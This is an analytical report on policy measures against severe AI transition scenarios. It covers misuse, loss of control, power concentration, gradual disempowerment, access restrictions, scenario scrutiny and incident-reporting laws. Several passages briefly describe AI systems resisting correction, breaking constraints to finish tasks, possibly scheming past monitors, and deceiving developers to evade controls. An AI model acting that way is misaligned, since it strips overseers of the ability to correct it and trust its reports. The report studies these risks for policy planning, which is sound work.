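# Reducing harm in severe AI transition scenarios: the measures, their feasibility and the political obstacles

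## What a severe AI transition is and why mitigation is hard

Artificial intelligence that can do most of the mental work people do would change economies, armies and governments, and the change could go badly. In a severe transition scenario, the arrival of such AI causes lasting harm on a national or global scale. A mitigation is any measure that makes such a scenario less likely or less harmful, for example a rule for companies that sell synthetic DNA, a treaty, a tax, or a law on what the police may do with AI. Mitigations are hard to plan because there is no earlier transition of this kind to learn from, and because the possible harms have quite different causes, so a measure against one can leave another unaffected or make it worse.

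### Five families of bad outcome

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2026), in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, sorts the bad outcomes into families that can overlap. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, work from a similar list and add war between great powers. Put together, the two lists give five families:

- Catastrophic misuse: an AI model gives a terrorist group or a criminal gang knowledge that only specialists used to have, such as how to make a pathogen. The group then carries out an attack on a scale it could not have managed alone.
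- Loss of control: developers train systems whose goals differ from what they intended, and hand them more and more work, including the building of their successors. The systems become capable enough to resist correction, and people can no longer stop them from doing harm.
- Concentration of power: AI does work for which rulers and owners once needed other people, so soldiers, officials and employees lose the power to refuse. A few people can then run a formerly democratic country without its consent.
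- Geopolitical shift or war: AI upsets the balance of power between states, or makes governments fear that it soon will. An authoritarian state comes to dominate the democracies, or one side attacks while it believes it has the upper hand.
- Accumulation of lesser failures: job losses, safety incidents, disinformation and international tension each stay short of catastrophe but together wear down trust and institutions. A crisis that a healthier society would have absorbed then does lasting damage.

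Barak looks at the families side by side partly because restricting access to AI helps against some of them and spreading access helps against others.

### The "hot mess"

Barak calls the accumulation of lesser failures a "hot mess". He thinks a good outcome is more likely than a bad one, but guesses that a bad one would come about this way. He compares it to the First World War, which no party intended as a four-year global conflict and which grew out of structural tensions and a single trigger. Most of the causes he lists are familiar from ordinary politics, such as inequality, disinformation and poor relations between states. A stranger possibility is that policy swings between rapid deployment and popular backlash until a country has autonomous weapons but no self-driving cars or medical AI. Another is that nuclear powers fear new defences will soon make their arsenals useless, which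 would give them a reason to use the weapons early.

He sketches one possible sequence. Voters blame AI for heavy job losses, and their hostility slows data centre construction. Compute, the chips and data centres that train and run AI, becomes scarce, and companies reserve it for their most lucrative clients. A terrorist group then uses AI in an attack that is serious though not catastrophic. The US government panics and bars new models from general release, so the strongest systems are used only in the companies' own research and in national security. Rumours spread about what these systems can do, and China gives up open models for a secret programme. The release ban, though a safety measure, helps start an arms race in which each side fears the other, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the race for the hydrogen bomb. Finally, one side believes it has a large but temporary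 lead, and strikes.

Barak offers no probability for the sequence, and the hot mess seems likely partly because he defines it so broadly, as a mixture of "none of the above" and "all of the above". *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) does rely on the same mechanism, describing a form of loss of control in which lesser disruptions weaken a society's resilience until a critical event tips it into catastrophe. But similar disruptions can also have a bearable outcome. In one of the fictional storylines written for policymakers in *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a research collective strips the safeguards from a freely downloadable model. Ransomware hits retailers, logistics networks and local governments, trust in digital news erodes, and major powers look away when the attacks hurt their rivals. Governments and companies then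 build up their defences, and the story ends with society constantly vigilant but well short of collapse.

### Gradual disempowerment

A society could also lose control of its future without any crisis. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) named this possibility, in which people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state. It overlaps with both loss of control and the accumulation of lesser failures, but it can happen without a triggering event, even if every AI system involved does exactly what its operator asked.

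Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people as well as they do mainly because they depend on them. Deliberate control, through voting, strikes, boycotts and choices about what to buy, is a smaller part of the reason. About 60% of US output goes to pay for labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of output, so businesses need people both as workers and as customers. A state needs taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Even ideas need people to hold and spread them, and ideas that ruin those people tend to die out with them. If AI can do the work, staff the security services and produce the culture more cheaply, economies, states and cultures will depend less on people. The nearest existing parallel is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income instead of taxes. Its government has less reason to care what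 citizens want, and it uses that income to buy the loyalty of elites and the army.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that even if people notice and object, the obvious remedies depend on institutions that are weakening at the same time. If a government taxes AI profits to pay every citizen an income, the payment replaces lost wages but also gives the state economic leverage over its citizens, who have lost their own leverage over the state. Companies that gain from replacing workers can also spend some of that money on influencing policy and public opinion.

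In the milder form of this process, relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but have less and less say in decisions. In the harsher form, absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI-driven businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The milder form would be hard to spot because growth figures could be excellent throughout. Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping disempowerment.

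### Who doubts these outcomes, and why

The philosopher Petr Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of this type show a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. He argues that they include the feedback that makes things worse but omit the feedback that would hold the decline back, such as protest, organised resistance and countries that take different paths. This objection is fair against any forecast of smooth decline, but it is weaker against Kulveit and colleagues' central argument that strikes and protests lose force once nobody depends on the people taking part. Jedlička also thinks the mere expectation of very powerful AI could cause a social rupture before the technology arrives.

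Barak is somewhat sceptical about loss of control. He observes that when current models fail, the failure stays close to the task. A model may follow the letter of an instruction but not its intent, or break an obvious constraint in order to finish. He mostly does not see models that pretend to do one job while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal, and as long as that holds, developers can use one model to monitor another. He cannot rule out that stronger systems will scheme in this way. (Barak has ties to OpenAI, a leading AI developer, though he writes in his own name.) By contrast, Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on extinction risk from AI, regard loss of control as the default result of building AI far more capable than people in the near term, because developers barely understand how their systems work and have no robust way to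 steer them. The two sides disagree mainly about how well the behaviour of today's models predicts that of future ones.

Some writers are sceptical of the economic fears. Barak expects voters in a working democracy to force the government to act if AI causes widespread hardship. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson wrote in 2023 that AI would probably lower many people's wages without creating mass joblessness. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho, who quotes this forecast in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), thinks it assumes that AI stays limited. He describes his own scenario, in which most people sink into misery, as a tail risk that is improbable but bad enough to need a plan.

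### The pace of AI progress in late 2026

By November 2026 AI was advancing fast and probably accelerating, at least on work whose results a computer can check. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the developer Anthropic from the inside between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that roughly 80% of the speed-up came from using AI in the research itself. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents, working alone, completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, up from 23% in March. AI is further behind on work that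 requires judgement. When METR had models design new tests for AI, its staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Forecasters draw very different conclusions from this record. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that AI systems that a company would prefer to the world's best human research team will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They see a 35 to 65% chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of such AI researchers arriving in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, counters that records of real work at OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter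 tasks than these forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

Mitigation is hard partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, guessed in January that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a human expert 24 hours. By early March, a new model was estimated at about 12 hours, up from about five for the previous leader, and she already considered her guess much too low. But the error range on the new estimate was 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. From this uncertainty, thezvi draws a sensible rule for planners: a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 breakthrough would leave, and also if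 it fails when the breakthrough comes later.

### Preventing, limiting, recovering

A measure can aim to prevent an event, limit the damage, or preserve the ability to recover. For an engineered pandemic, screening orders for synthetic DNA and having AI models refuse to help with pathogens make an attack less likely. Early detection of new viruses, protective equipment and rapid vaccines make it less deadly. Recovery depends on hospitals, supply chains and governments that still function afterwards, and on people who still know how to run them. Barak regards refusals by models mainly as a way to gain time for the other defences, because open models keep improving and nobody will be able to block access to dangerous advice forever.

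The right mix of measures depends on the family of scenarios. If AI systems or a small group of people seize control, there is little chance of limiting the damage afterwards, because the event disables those who would respond, so planners have to invest in prevention and in a way to stop early. Barnett and Scher propose an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand, which governments would build before deciding to use it. They argue that even people who doubt the danger of losing control should want this, because the monitoring involved would also help against terrorism and instability.

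Gradual disempowerment has no single event to prevent, so the ability to recover matters most. People keep that ability as long as they have enough leverage, as voters, workers, taxpayers and officials, to reverse changes they dislike. But some steps cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) on the internet.

### Capture, lag and coordination failure

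Even a well-designed measure needs the approval of the people and institutions that would enact it. Political capture occurs when a narrow group bends public decisions towards its own interests through money, information, personnel or control of office. For example, a small town's council might let local builders write the building code because nobody else understands it. This is also regulatory capture, in which the captured body writes or enforces rules for the people who captured it. On a larger scale, Kulveit and colleagues point to the tobacco industry, which for decades used its wealth to shape state policy and public attitudes.

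Institutional lag is the time between a change in AI and an effective public response to it. This lag varies greatly from one problem to another. Barak contrasts the quick response to COVID-19 with the slow response to climate change, and worries that AI may be more like climate change, a diffuse and disputed problem that builds slowly and then suddenly accelerates. He also notes that legislatures and courts have adapted to AI much more slowly than the executive they are supposed to check.

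In a coordination failure, all parties end up worse off because none will hold back alone. When the front row at a concert stands up to see better, the rows behind have to stand too, and soon everybody is standing with no better view than before. Companies face the same pressure over AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand decisions to machines. States that fear falling behind a rival have a similar reason to press on.

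These obstacles reinforce one another. In Carvalho's scenario, rivalry between states leads to political capture. That rivalry and a desire for growth push policymakers to regulate AI companies more lightly than everyone else. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries, such as energy and logistics, and become powerful enough to punish a country by cutting off essential services.

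In this scenario companies use their influence to steer the state, but officeholders can also use AI for their own ends, which calls for different safeguards. Barak imagines a data centre full of AI tax inspectors that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign when a government sent them after its opponents. The extreme case is an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group seizes power illegitimately by relying on AI in place of human supporters. A law that puts AI companies under tight government command restrains the companies but gives officeholders more power, while a law that keeps the government at a distance has the opposite effect. The two dangers can also merge, as when Carvalho's companies eventually become partners in the state's security apparatus and neither side has much reason to restrain the other.

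## Choosing measures that help in one scenario without worsening another

### Restricting access or spreading it

Many mitigations change who can use the most capable AI models. A government can limit these models to approved users, or it can let anyone use them and let developers publish the weights. If it restricts access, a terrorist will find it harder to get help with a pathogen, but the approved users gain an advantage over everyone else. When those users are the government and a few companies, concentration of power becomes more likely. Broad access reduces that advantage but makes dangerous capabilities available to more people. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) quotes a 2019 paper in which Whittlestone and Ovadya already weighed the risk of malicious use against the risk of concentrated power.

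Barak calls this the choice between control and distribution. He thinks both extremes would end badly, but he leans towards distribution and wants restrictions to target specific, measurable risks. He expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, because a hospital or city hall that cannot afford security staff could have AI install its updates and watch its network around the clock. He is less sure that AI will favour defenders against biological weapons, and he accepts some restrictions there. To guard against concentration of power, he wants oversight bodies, the press and ordinary citizens to have strong models, since they will otherwise struggle to check a government that uses such models.

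Barak also objects to reserving the best models for national security and the companies' own research. He argues that these are the riskiest uses and that fewer outsiders would notice a failure there. In his view, a developer who trusts a model enough to let it build its successor should also be able to make a version safe enough for the public. Much of the protection would come from monitoring, which could deter misuse. A North Korean intelligence officer has little reason to avoid an American model if the only risk is a refusal, but might stay away if using it could expose the whole operation. To protect privacy, Barak would have AI monitors read the conversations under strict rules about what they may report. All this assumes that the model stays on the developer's servers. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that a developer who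 publishes the weights can neither monitor use nor withdraw access.

The best argument for tighter control starts from this irreversibility. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top open models fill about one terabyte, so anybody can copy them, and a government could hardly prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would weaken governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo. He considers the political influence of AI companies reversible, but the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. Governments can later relax rules that prove too strict, but they may be unable to repair the harm from rules that were too loose. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) adds that the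 lack of a catastrophe so far does not show that open models are safe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI to fissile material and argues that terrorists are too unpredictable for states to rely on deterring them, so states must keep them from getting the chips, research secrets and weights.

This is a strong argument against publishing the weights of a dangerous model, but a weaker one for giving a few people exclusive use of it. Barnett's list covers ways to lose control over AI development but omits the possibility that a small group uses restricted AI to take power, which could be just as hard to undo. He would prefer that nobody trained such a model, because containing it afterwards would require monitoring even small clusters of chips. A limit on training also avoids giving approved users a privileged position. Barak warns that very intrusive inspections could also concentrate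 power. He was pleasantly surprised, however, that *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed proposal for slowing AI down, combines restraint with open research and wide access.

Restrictions may also achieve less than their supporters hope. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* cites estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, so a rule that covers only closed models delays a determined attacker by roughly that long. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that no single country can contain models that people everywhere can copy, and that restriction alone may make their use harder to see without making it much safer. This argument is persuasive for models already in circulation, but it does not address Barnett's aim of stopping a far more dangerous model before anyone trains it.

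Some proposals try to make AI safer through restrictions while reducing the political danger those restrictions create. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes having qualified outsiders test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only on these grounds and with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei runs Anthropic, which has an interest in the outcome because the tests would bind it but might burden smaller rivals more. He also warns that AI could enable a sudden seizure of power, so his plan depends heavily on how well its safeguards would prevent a government from abusing it.

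### Listing scenarios and tracing effects

Planners can manage such conflicts by checking each measure against several scenarios before they commit to it. They first need a list of scenarios that wasn't chosen to favour a particular measure. The Centre for Future Generations, the think tank behind the storylines in *Advanced AI*, started with 25 factors that could change important decisions and kept nine that were reasonably independent, such as whether AI can automate AI research and whether a binding international agreement exists. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives 512 combinations. The Centre discarded those it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and sorted the rest into about ten types.

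Leaving out scenarios can bias the result. The Centre excluded futures in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse. It considered misuse more relevant to policy and wanted to keep the number of scenarios manageable, though it did not think these futures unlikely. Anyone who used this set to judge open models would never see a case in which openness went well. A useful check is whether each measure under consideration does badly in at least one scenario on the list.

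Planners can also use the five scenarios in *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which GO-Science, the British government's science office, built from six major uncertainties. GO-Science deliberately left out any action by the UK government, so an official can add a policy and ask what would change. The scenarios can overlap, and GO-Science expects the real future to contain elements of each.

The next task is to compare each scenario with and without the measure. The effects usually reach people who aren't named in the rule. *GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well AI can predict the effects of policies, uses the US export controls of October 2022 as an example. The controls barred sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chipmakers lobbied to change the thresholds, foundries and allied countries rearranged their supply chains, and China responded with its own controls. A planner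 who looked only at China's access to chips would have missed most of these effects.

Tracing also shows whether a proposed fix addresses the actual problem. If a country makes its cloud companies report large training runs, developers can avoid the rule by training abroad, and higher fines at home would not change that. Le and colleagues suggest instead that chip suppliers and cloud companies check who their customers are, or that partner countries report to one another.

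### Asking who could block a measure

For each measure, planners should also list who can block it and what they want. Le and colleagues assume that politicians want re-election, voters care about jobs and living costs, AI companies want profit and speed, security agencies want an advantage over rivals, and AI safety is a minor concern for all of them. In a small set of eleven real measures, all three that combined strong public concern with low or moderate costs to industry passed, including bans on AI voices in scam calls. Four of the five that were costly to industry failed.

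Le and colleagues then multiply a measure's chance of adoption by its effectiveness if adopted. Requiring a licence to train frontier models is rated 0.8 for effectiveness but has only an 8% chance of adoption, so its combined score is 0.06. The ban on AI voices scores 0.66. These figures are rough guesses because they come partly from language models role-playing politicians and companies. The same method correctly predicted 37 of 48 real decisions, but those decisions dated from 2023 to 2025, and some of the outcomes may have been in the models' training data.

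The multiplication can also mislead, because it favours popular measures against small harms. A ban on scam calls does nothing about an engineered pandemic, and Le and colleagues say that frontier controls are what address catastrophic risk. A low score is a better reason to redesign a measure than to drop it. In their simulation, phasing the licence in over three years and helping affected workers raised its overall score from 0.03 to 0.19. The simulated chance of adopting the licence also rose from 8% to 82% after an attack on the power grid, so it may be worth drafting some unpopular measures in advance. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) uses broader criteria, weighing harm reduction against expert estimates of cost, public opinion and political viability.

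### Scenario scrutiny

Tables of effects can hide a vague plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, proposes testing a measure more strictly by writing a detailed and plausible story in which it makes the world better. If nobody can write one, the measure probably has a serious flaw. The writer keeps asking what happens next and whether "the world is in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already done whatever best serves their interests given what the others are doing. This differs from scenario planning, which explores many futures rather than testing one particular plan.

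The test exposes several kinds of weakness. Some proposals sound agreeable but have little content, such as a call for "democratic" AI development that does not specify who would decide what. Others rest on a poor analogy. Retraining helped workers after earlier waves of automation, but in a scenario where AI can do all office work, its advocates have to explain which jobs people would retrain for, and how long those jobs would last once AI had also improved robots. Advocates of a plan to "beat China" to advanced AI have to explain what the United States would do with its lead during the year before China caught up.

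Writing out a scenario can also show that a plan needs something that does not exist yet. In its own later scenario, the AI Futures Project wanted the United States and China to agree on a pause before either had an AI that could outperform the best human programmers. It then realised that much of the technology for checking such an agreement was missing, so it added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it and changed its recommendations for the present.

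In other cases the measure works but hardly affects the outcome. In *AI 2027*, an American company with a Chinese rival two months behind uses a system it does not fully trust to speed up its research. The company can continue and risk losing control, or stop and lose its lead. A law making the company pay for damage would not help much with that choice. AI Futures Project accepts that such a law could still be useful against misuse, or as part of a larger package. For small measures, it suggests finding a story in which the measure matters and then asking how far that story departs from the most likely course of events.

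A planner applying the method to restricted access might write this story. The US government reacts to an attempted attack by limiting the strongest models to fifty approved organisations. Companies left off the list lobby to join it, and those with friends in the governing party succeed. A regional hospital fails to get on the list, and criminals using an open model from abroad break into its outdated network. The agency that runs the list can now ruin a business by removing it, and a later president uses that power. Every step follows from ordinary incentives. The planner could add published criteria, a right of appeal to a court and automatic access for hospitals, then rewrite the story to see who would try to get around the new rules.

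Scenario scrutiny has risks. A vivid story feels more probable than it is, and readers may argue about details that do not matter. The author may also grow more confident despite having skipped the difficult parts. The AI Futures Project therefore recommends writing several stories with different starting points, and regards passing the test as necessary but not sufficient for a good policy. One reader objected that the equilibrium test fails with leaders who act on ego or whim. The group replied, in effect, that characters may act against their interests as long as the author explains why. A planner can also add a version in which a leader behaves erratically and check whether the measure still works.

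### A worked example

Once planners have traced the effects, they can compare measures with simple arithmetic. The invented scores in this example show how much each measure reduces harm in three scenarios, and a negative score means the measure adds to the harm. The evaluators are independent experts who test models inside the companies.

| Measure | Misuse | Loss of control | Power concentration | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 80/10/10 | Largest regret |
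|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Restricted access | +30 | +10 | -25 | 5 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Broad access | -10 | 0 | +20 | 3.3 | -6 | 40 |
| Independent evaluators | +10 | +15 | +10 | 11.7 | 10.5 | 20 |

With equal weights, the evaluators score highest by a clear margin. If a planner gives misuse 80% of the weight and the other two scenarios 10% each, restricted access scores highest, with 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 - 0.1 × 25 = 22.5. If the other two scenarios share the remaining weight equally, restricted access leads when misuse gets more than half of the weight, and the evaluators lead when it gets less. Broad access leads if concentration of power gets more than about 64%. Two people who disagree about restricting access can use such a calculation to find out whether they disagree about the effects or about the weights.

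The weights combine a judgement of how likely each scenario is with a judgement of how much it matters. The second is a value judgement that no calculation can supply. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) argue in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that every method of policy analysis contains such judgements and should make them visible. Their tool scores how strongly a proposal emphasises aims such as safety or competition, but does not estimate whether the proposal would work.

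Planners who cannot agree on weights can compare regrets. A measure's regret is the gap between its score in a scenario and the best score available there. If power becomes concentrated, restricted access scores -25 and broad access scores +20, so restricted access has a regret of 45. Broad access has its largest regret under misuse, where it scores 40 points below restricted access. The evaluators' regret never exceeds 20, so they are the safest choice for planners who want to avoid a bad mistake. But comparing regrets doesn't account for probability, so one extreme and unlikely scenario can decide the result.

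The evaluators also score well because the example assumes that they are competent and honest. If they were only half as effective, their equal-weight average would drop to 5.8, barely above that of restricted access. An average can also hide a disaster, since a gain against misuse can offset a dictatorship. A planner can prevent this by rejecting any measure that scores below a fixed limit in any scenario. A limit of -15 would rule out restricted access unless its supporters redesigned it.

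### Expert ratings of mitigations

Real scores need evidence, and much of the available evidence is expert opinion. The most relevant survey is already old, dating from August 2024, when the current models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. For *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 303 experts to rate 27 measures that AI developers could take, and 76 completed the survey. These experts judged each measure against four risks: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, threats to public safety such as chemical and biological weapons, and harmful bias.

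The experts rated most of the measures well. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% agreed that reporting safety incidents and sharing security information would be effective. For assessing risks before a model's release, 70 to 86% agreed, and for outside audits before release, 62 to 87% did. When the experts chose the ten measures that would work best together, almost two-thirds included outside audits. They were more sceptical of measures that relied on a company's internal processes without independent oversight.

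The results look even better for technical feasibility. At least 91% of the experts accepted each measure as feasible, although Uuk and colleagues counted everyone who did not tick "not feasible" as accepting it. Identity checks on customers drew the most objections, from 9% of the experts. The question covered only whether the science and technology were mature enough, not whether a parliament would pass a measure or a company would resist it. People from industry, who might have known more about the practical difficulties, made up 17% of those invited but only 8% of the respondents.

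Uuk and colleagues also told the experts to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. These assumptions make the measures easier to compare, but they exclude political capture and institutional lag, which often make measures fail. The percentages show how many experts expected a measure to help, not how much harm it would prevent, and the survey largely left out costs. It also had no answer option for a measure that reduces one risk and increases another, and its four risks did not include loss of control or a seizure of power. It therefore could not have produced the negative scores in the worked example, which matter most for the conflict over access.

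No later survey seems to have filled this gap by rating a broad range of governance measures for both effectiveness and feasibility. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked about the importance and tractability of technical research on AI reliability and security, and left governance for future work. According to *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of risk. It covered how severe the risks were and who should deal with them, but not which mitigations would work, and it recommends a separate study of that.

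Planners can still use the 2024 ratings to draw up a shortlist, and the experts' comments are often more useful than the percentages. Several said, for example, that a risk assessment is of little use if the company that wants to release the model carries it out alone. To estimate the size of a measure's effect, planners need records of what changed after its introduction, such as the number of incidents and the cost of compliance. Uuk and colleagues call for such data. Until it exists, a planner should enter each score as a range and check whether the preferred measure still ranks first at the pessimistic end.

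## Detecting a dangerous turn and responding to incidents

An incident report reduces harm only if somebody acts on it. The experts Uuk and colleagues surveyed rated reporting highly, but it is only one of six steps. Somebody has to notice that an AI system is doing something dangerous, report it, assess whether the danger is real, decide on a response, contain the system, and help those affected recover. A planner needs to know who does each step and with what legal power.

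Three US states have turned parts of this chain into law. The California Legislature acted first, with *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, copy much of its wording. All three apply to frontier developers, which they define as those who train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, have the heaviest duties.

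### Observing

The developer is usually the first to see a problem, because the most capable models run inside the company before anyone else can use them. All three laws require a large developer to publish a framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks and handles incidents. It must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. In California the company can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, while in New York the responsible office has to agree.

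The state therefore sees what the company looked for and chose to summarise, but employees can reveal more. The California Legislature barred developers from silencing or punishing staff who tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows that such a disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who raised a concern monthly updates, and inform the directors every quarter, excluding any director accused in the complaint.

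This protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who finds evidence of such a risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law. Illinois adopted most of the same rules but left out the burden-of-proof rule. New York dropped whistleblower protection and outside audits from its final act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

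Illinois is the only one of the three to require an independent audit. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

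These are sensible safeguards, but the audit checks whether the company has complied with the law's transparency rules and its own framework, and doesn't establish whether a model is safe. A company with a weak framework could therefore pass. The Illinois General Assembly also allowed the company to redact the copy it gives to the state. Neither SB 53 nor SB 315 gives officials a right to inspect the models.

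### Reporting

All three laws use the same definition of a critical safety incident, the event that a developer has to report. It covers four situations:

- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A catastrophic risk is one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon.
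- The developer loses control of a model, and somebody dies or suffers injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Under this definition, deception by a model is the only incident a company must report before anyone is harmed. If thieves copy the weights of a company's best model and nobody gets hurt, the company does not have to report the theft, although it may be impossible to undo. The definition also excludes slower scenarios. Many small failures do not count as a "single incident", and lawful activity of the federal government does not count as a catastrophic risk, even if it helps a few people gain power.

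The laws differ more in their deadlines and in who receives the report:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
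| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company determines, or has facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours after the company has facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes | No | Yes |
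| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| First yearly summary of incidents due | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2029 |

The effective dates come from three client notes by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine: *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) and *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). So in late 2026, only California's deadlines are in effect.

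The "reasonable belief" standard in New York and Illinois matters as much as the shorter deadline. A company in California can investigate for weeks before concluding that it has discovered an incident. In the other two states, the 72 hours begin once the company has good reason to believe an incident occurred, even if it has not finished investigating.

The fines are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of yearly revenue for a developer that only just counts as large. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones can be fined for failing to do so, which exempts a start-up with a frontier model and modest revenue from the fines.

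Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models, those that can do many kinds of task. It requires developers of such models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, as Mehta (2026) explains in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*. A code of practice from July 2025 fills in the details. The EU rules are stronger than the American state laws in that they require the testing itself, while the states mainly require companies to describe their testing. The EU rules are weaker on internal use. Mehta points out that a tool built purely for internal use largely escapes them, whereas the three state laws do cover such tools, at least through the summaries that large developers must send.

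### Assessing

The three state offices must review every incident report from a developer, but they have no deadline. Mehta finds that no federal agency has a mandate to receive compulsory reports of AI incidents. The obvious candidates are the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, and CAISI, the federal centre that evaluates AI models. The government redirected CAISI towards standards and innovation in 2025.

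Whoever assesses the reports will have to deal with false alarms. Suppose a serious event has a 2% chance of happening in any year, and a warning system raises the alarm in 90% of the years with such an event and 10% of the years without one. On average, 20 out of every 1,000 years would have a serious event, and the system would raise the alarm in 18 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 98 of the other 980 years. Only 18 of the 116 alarms, or about 16%, would be real.

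Most alarms are false because years without a serious event are far more common than years with one. Detecting every event would raise the share of correct alarms only from 16% to 17%, whereas cutting false alarms from 10% to 1% of years without an event would raise it to 65%. An alarm raises the estimated chance of a serious event from 2% to 16%, which makes the system worth having but is a poor basis for shutting down an industry. If there is no alarm, the estimate falls to about 0.2%.

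This is the case for a graduated response. Suppose a full halt causes losses of 10 units, and a lighter step, such as cutting a system off from the internet while a separate team investigates, causes losses of 1. If officials order a halt at every alarm, losses total 1,160 units over the 1,000 years, mostly from false alarms. Suppose they instead take the lighter step first and order a halt only when the separate team confirms the danger. If that team has the same error rates as the original alarm, it would confirm about 26 alarms, roughly 62% of them real, and total losses would fall to 376 units.

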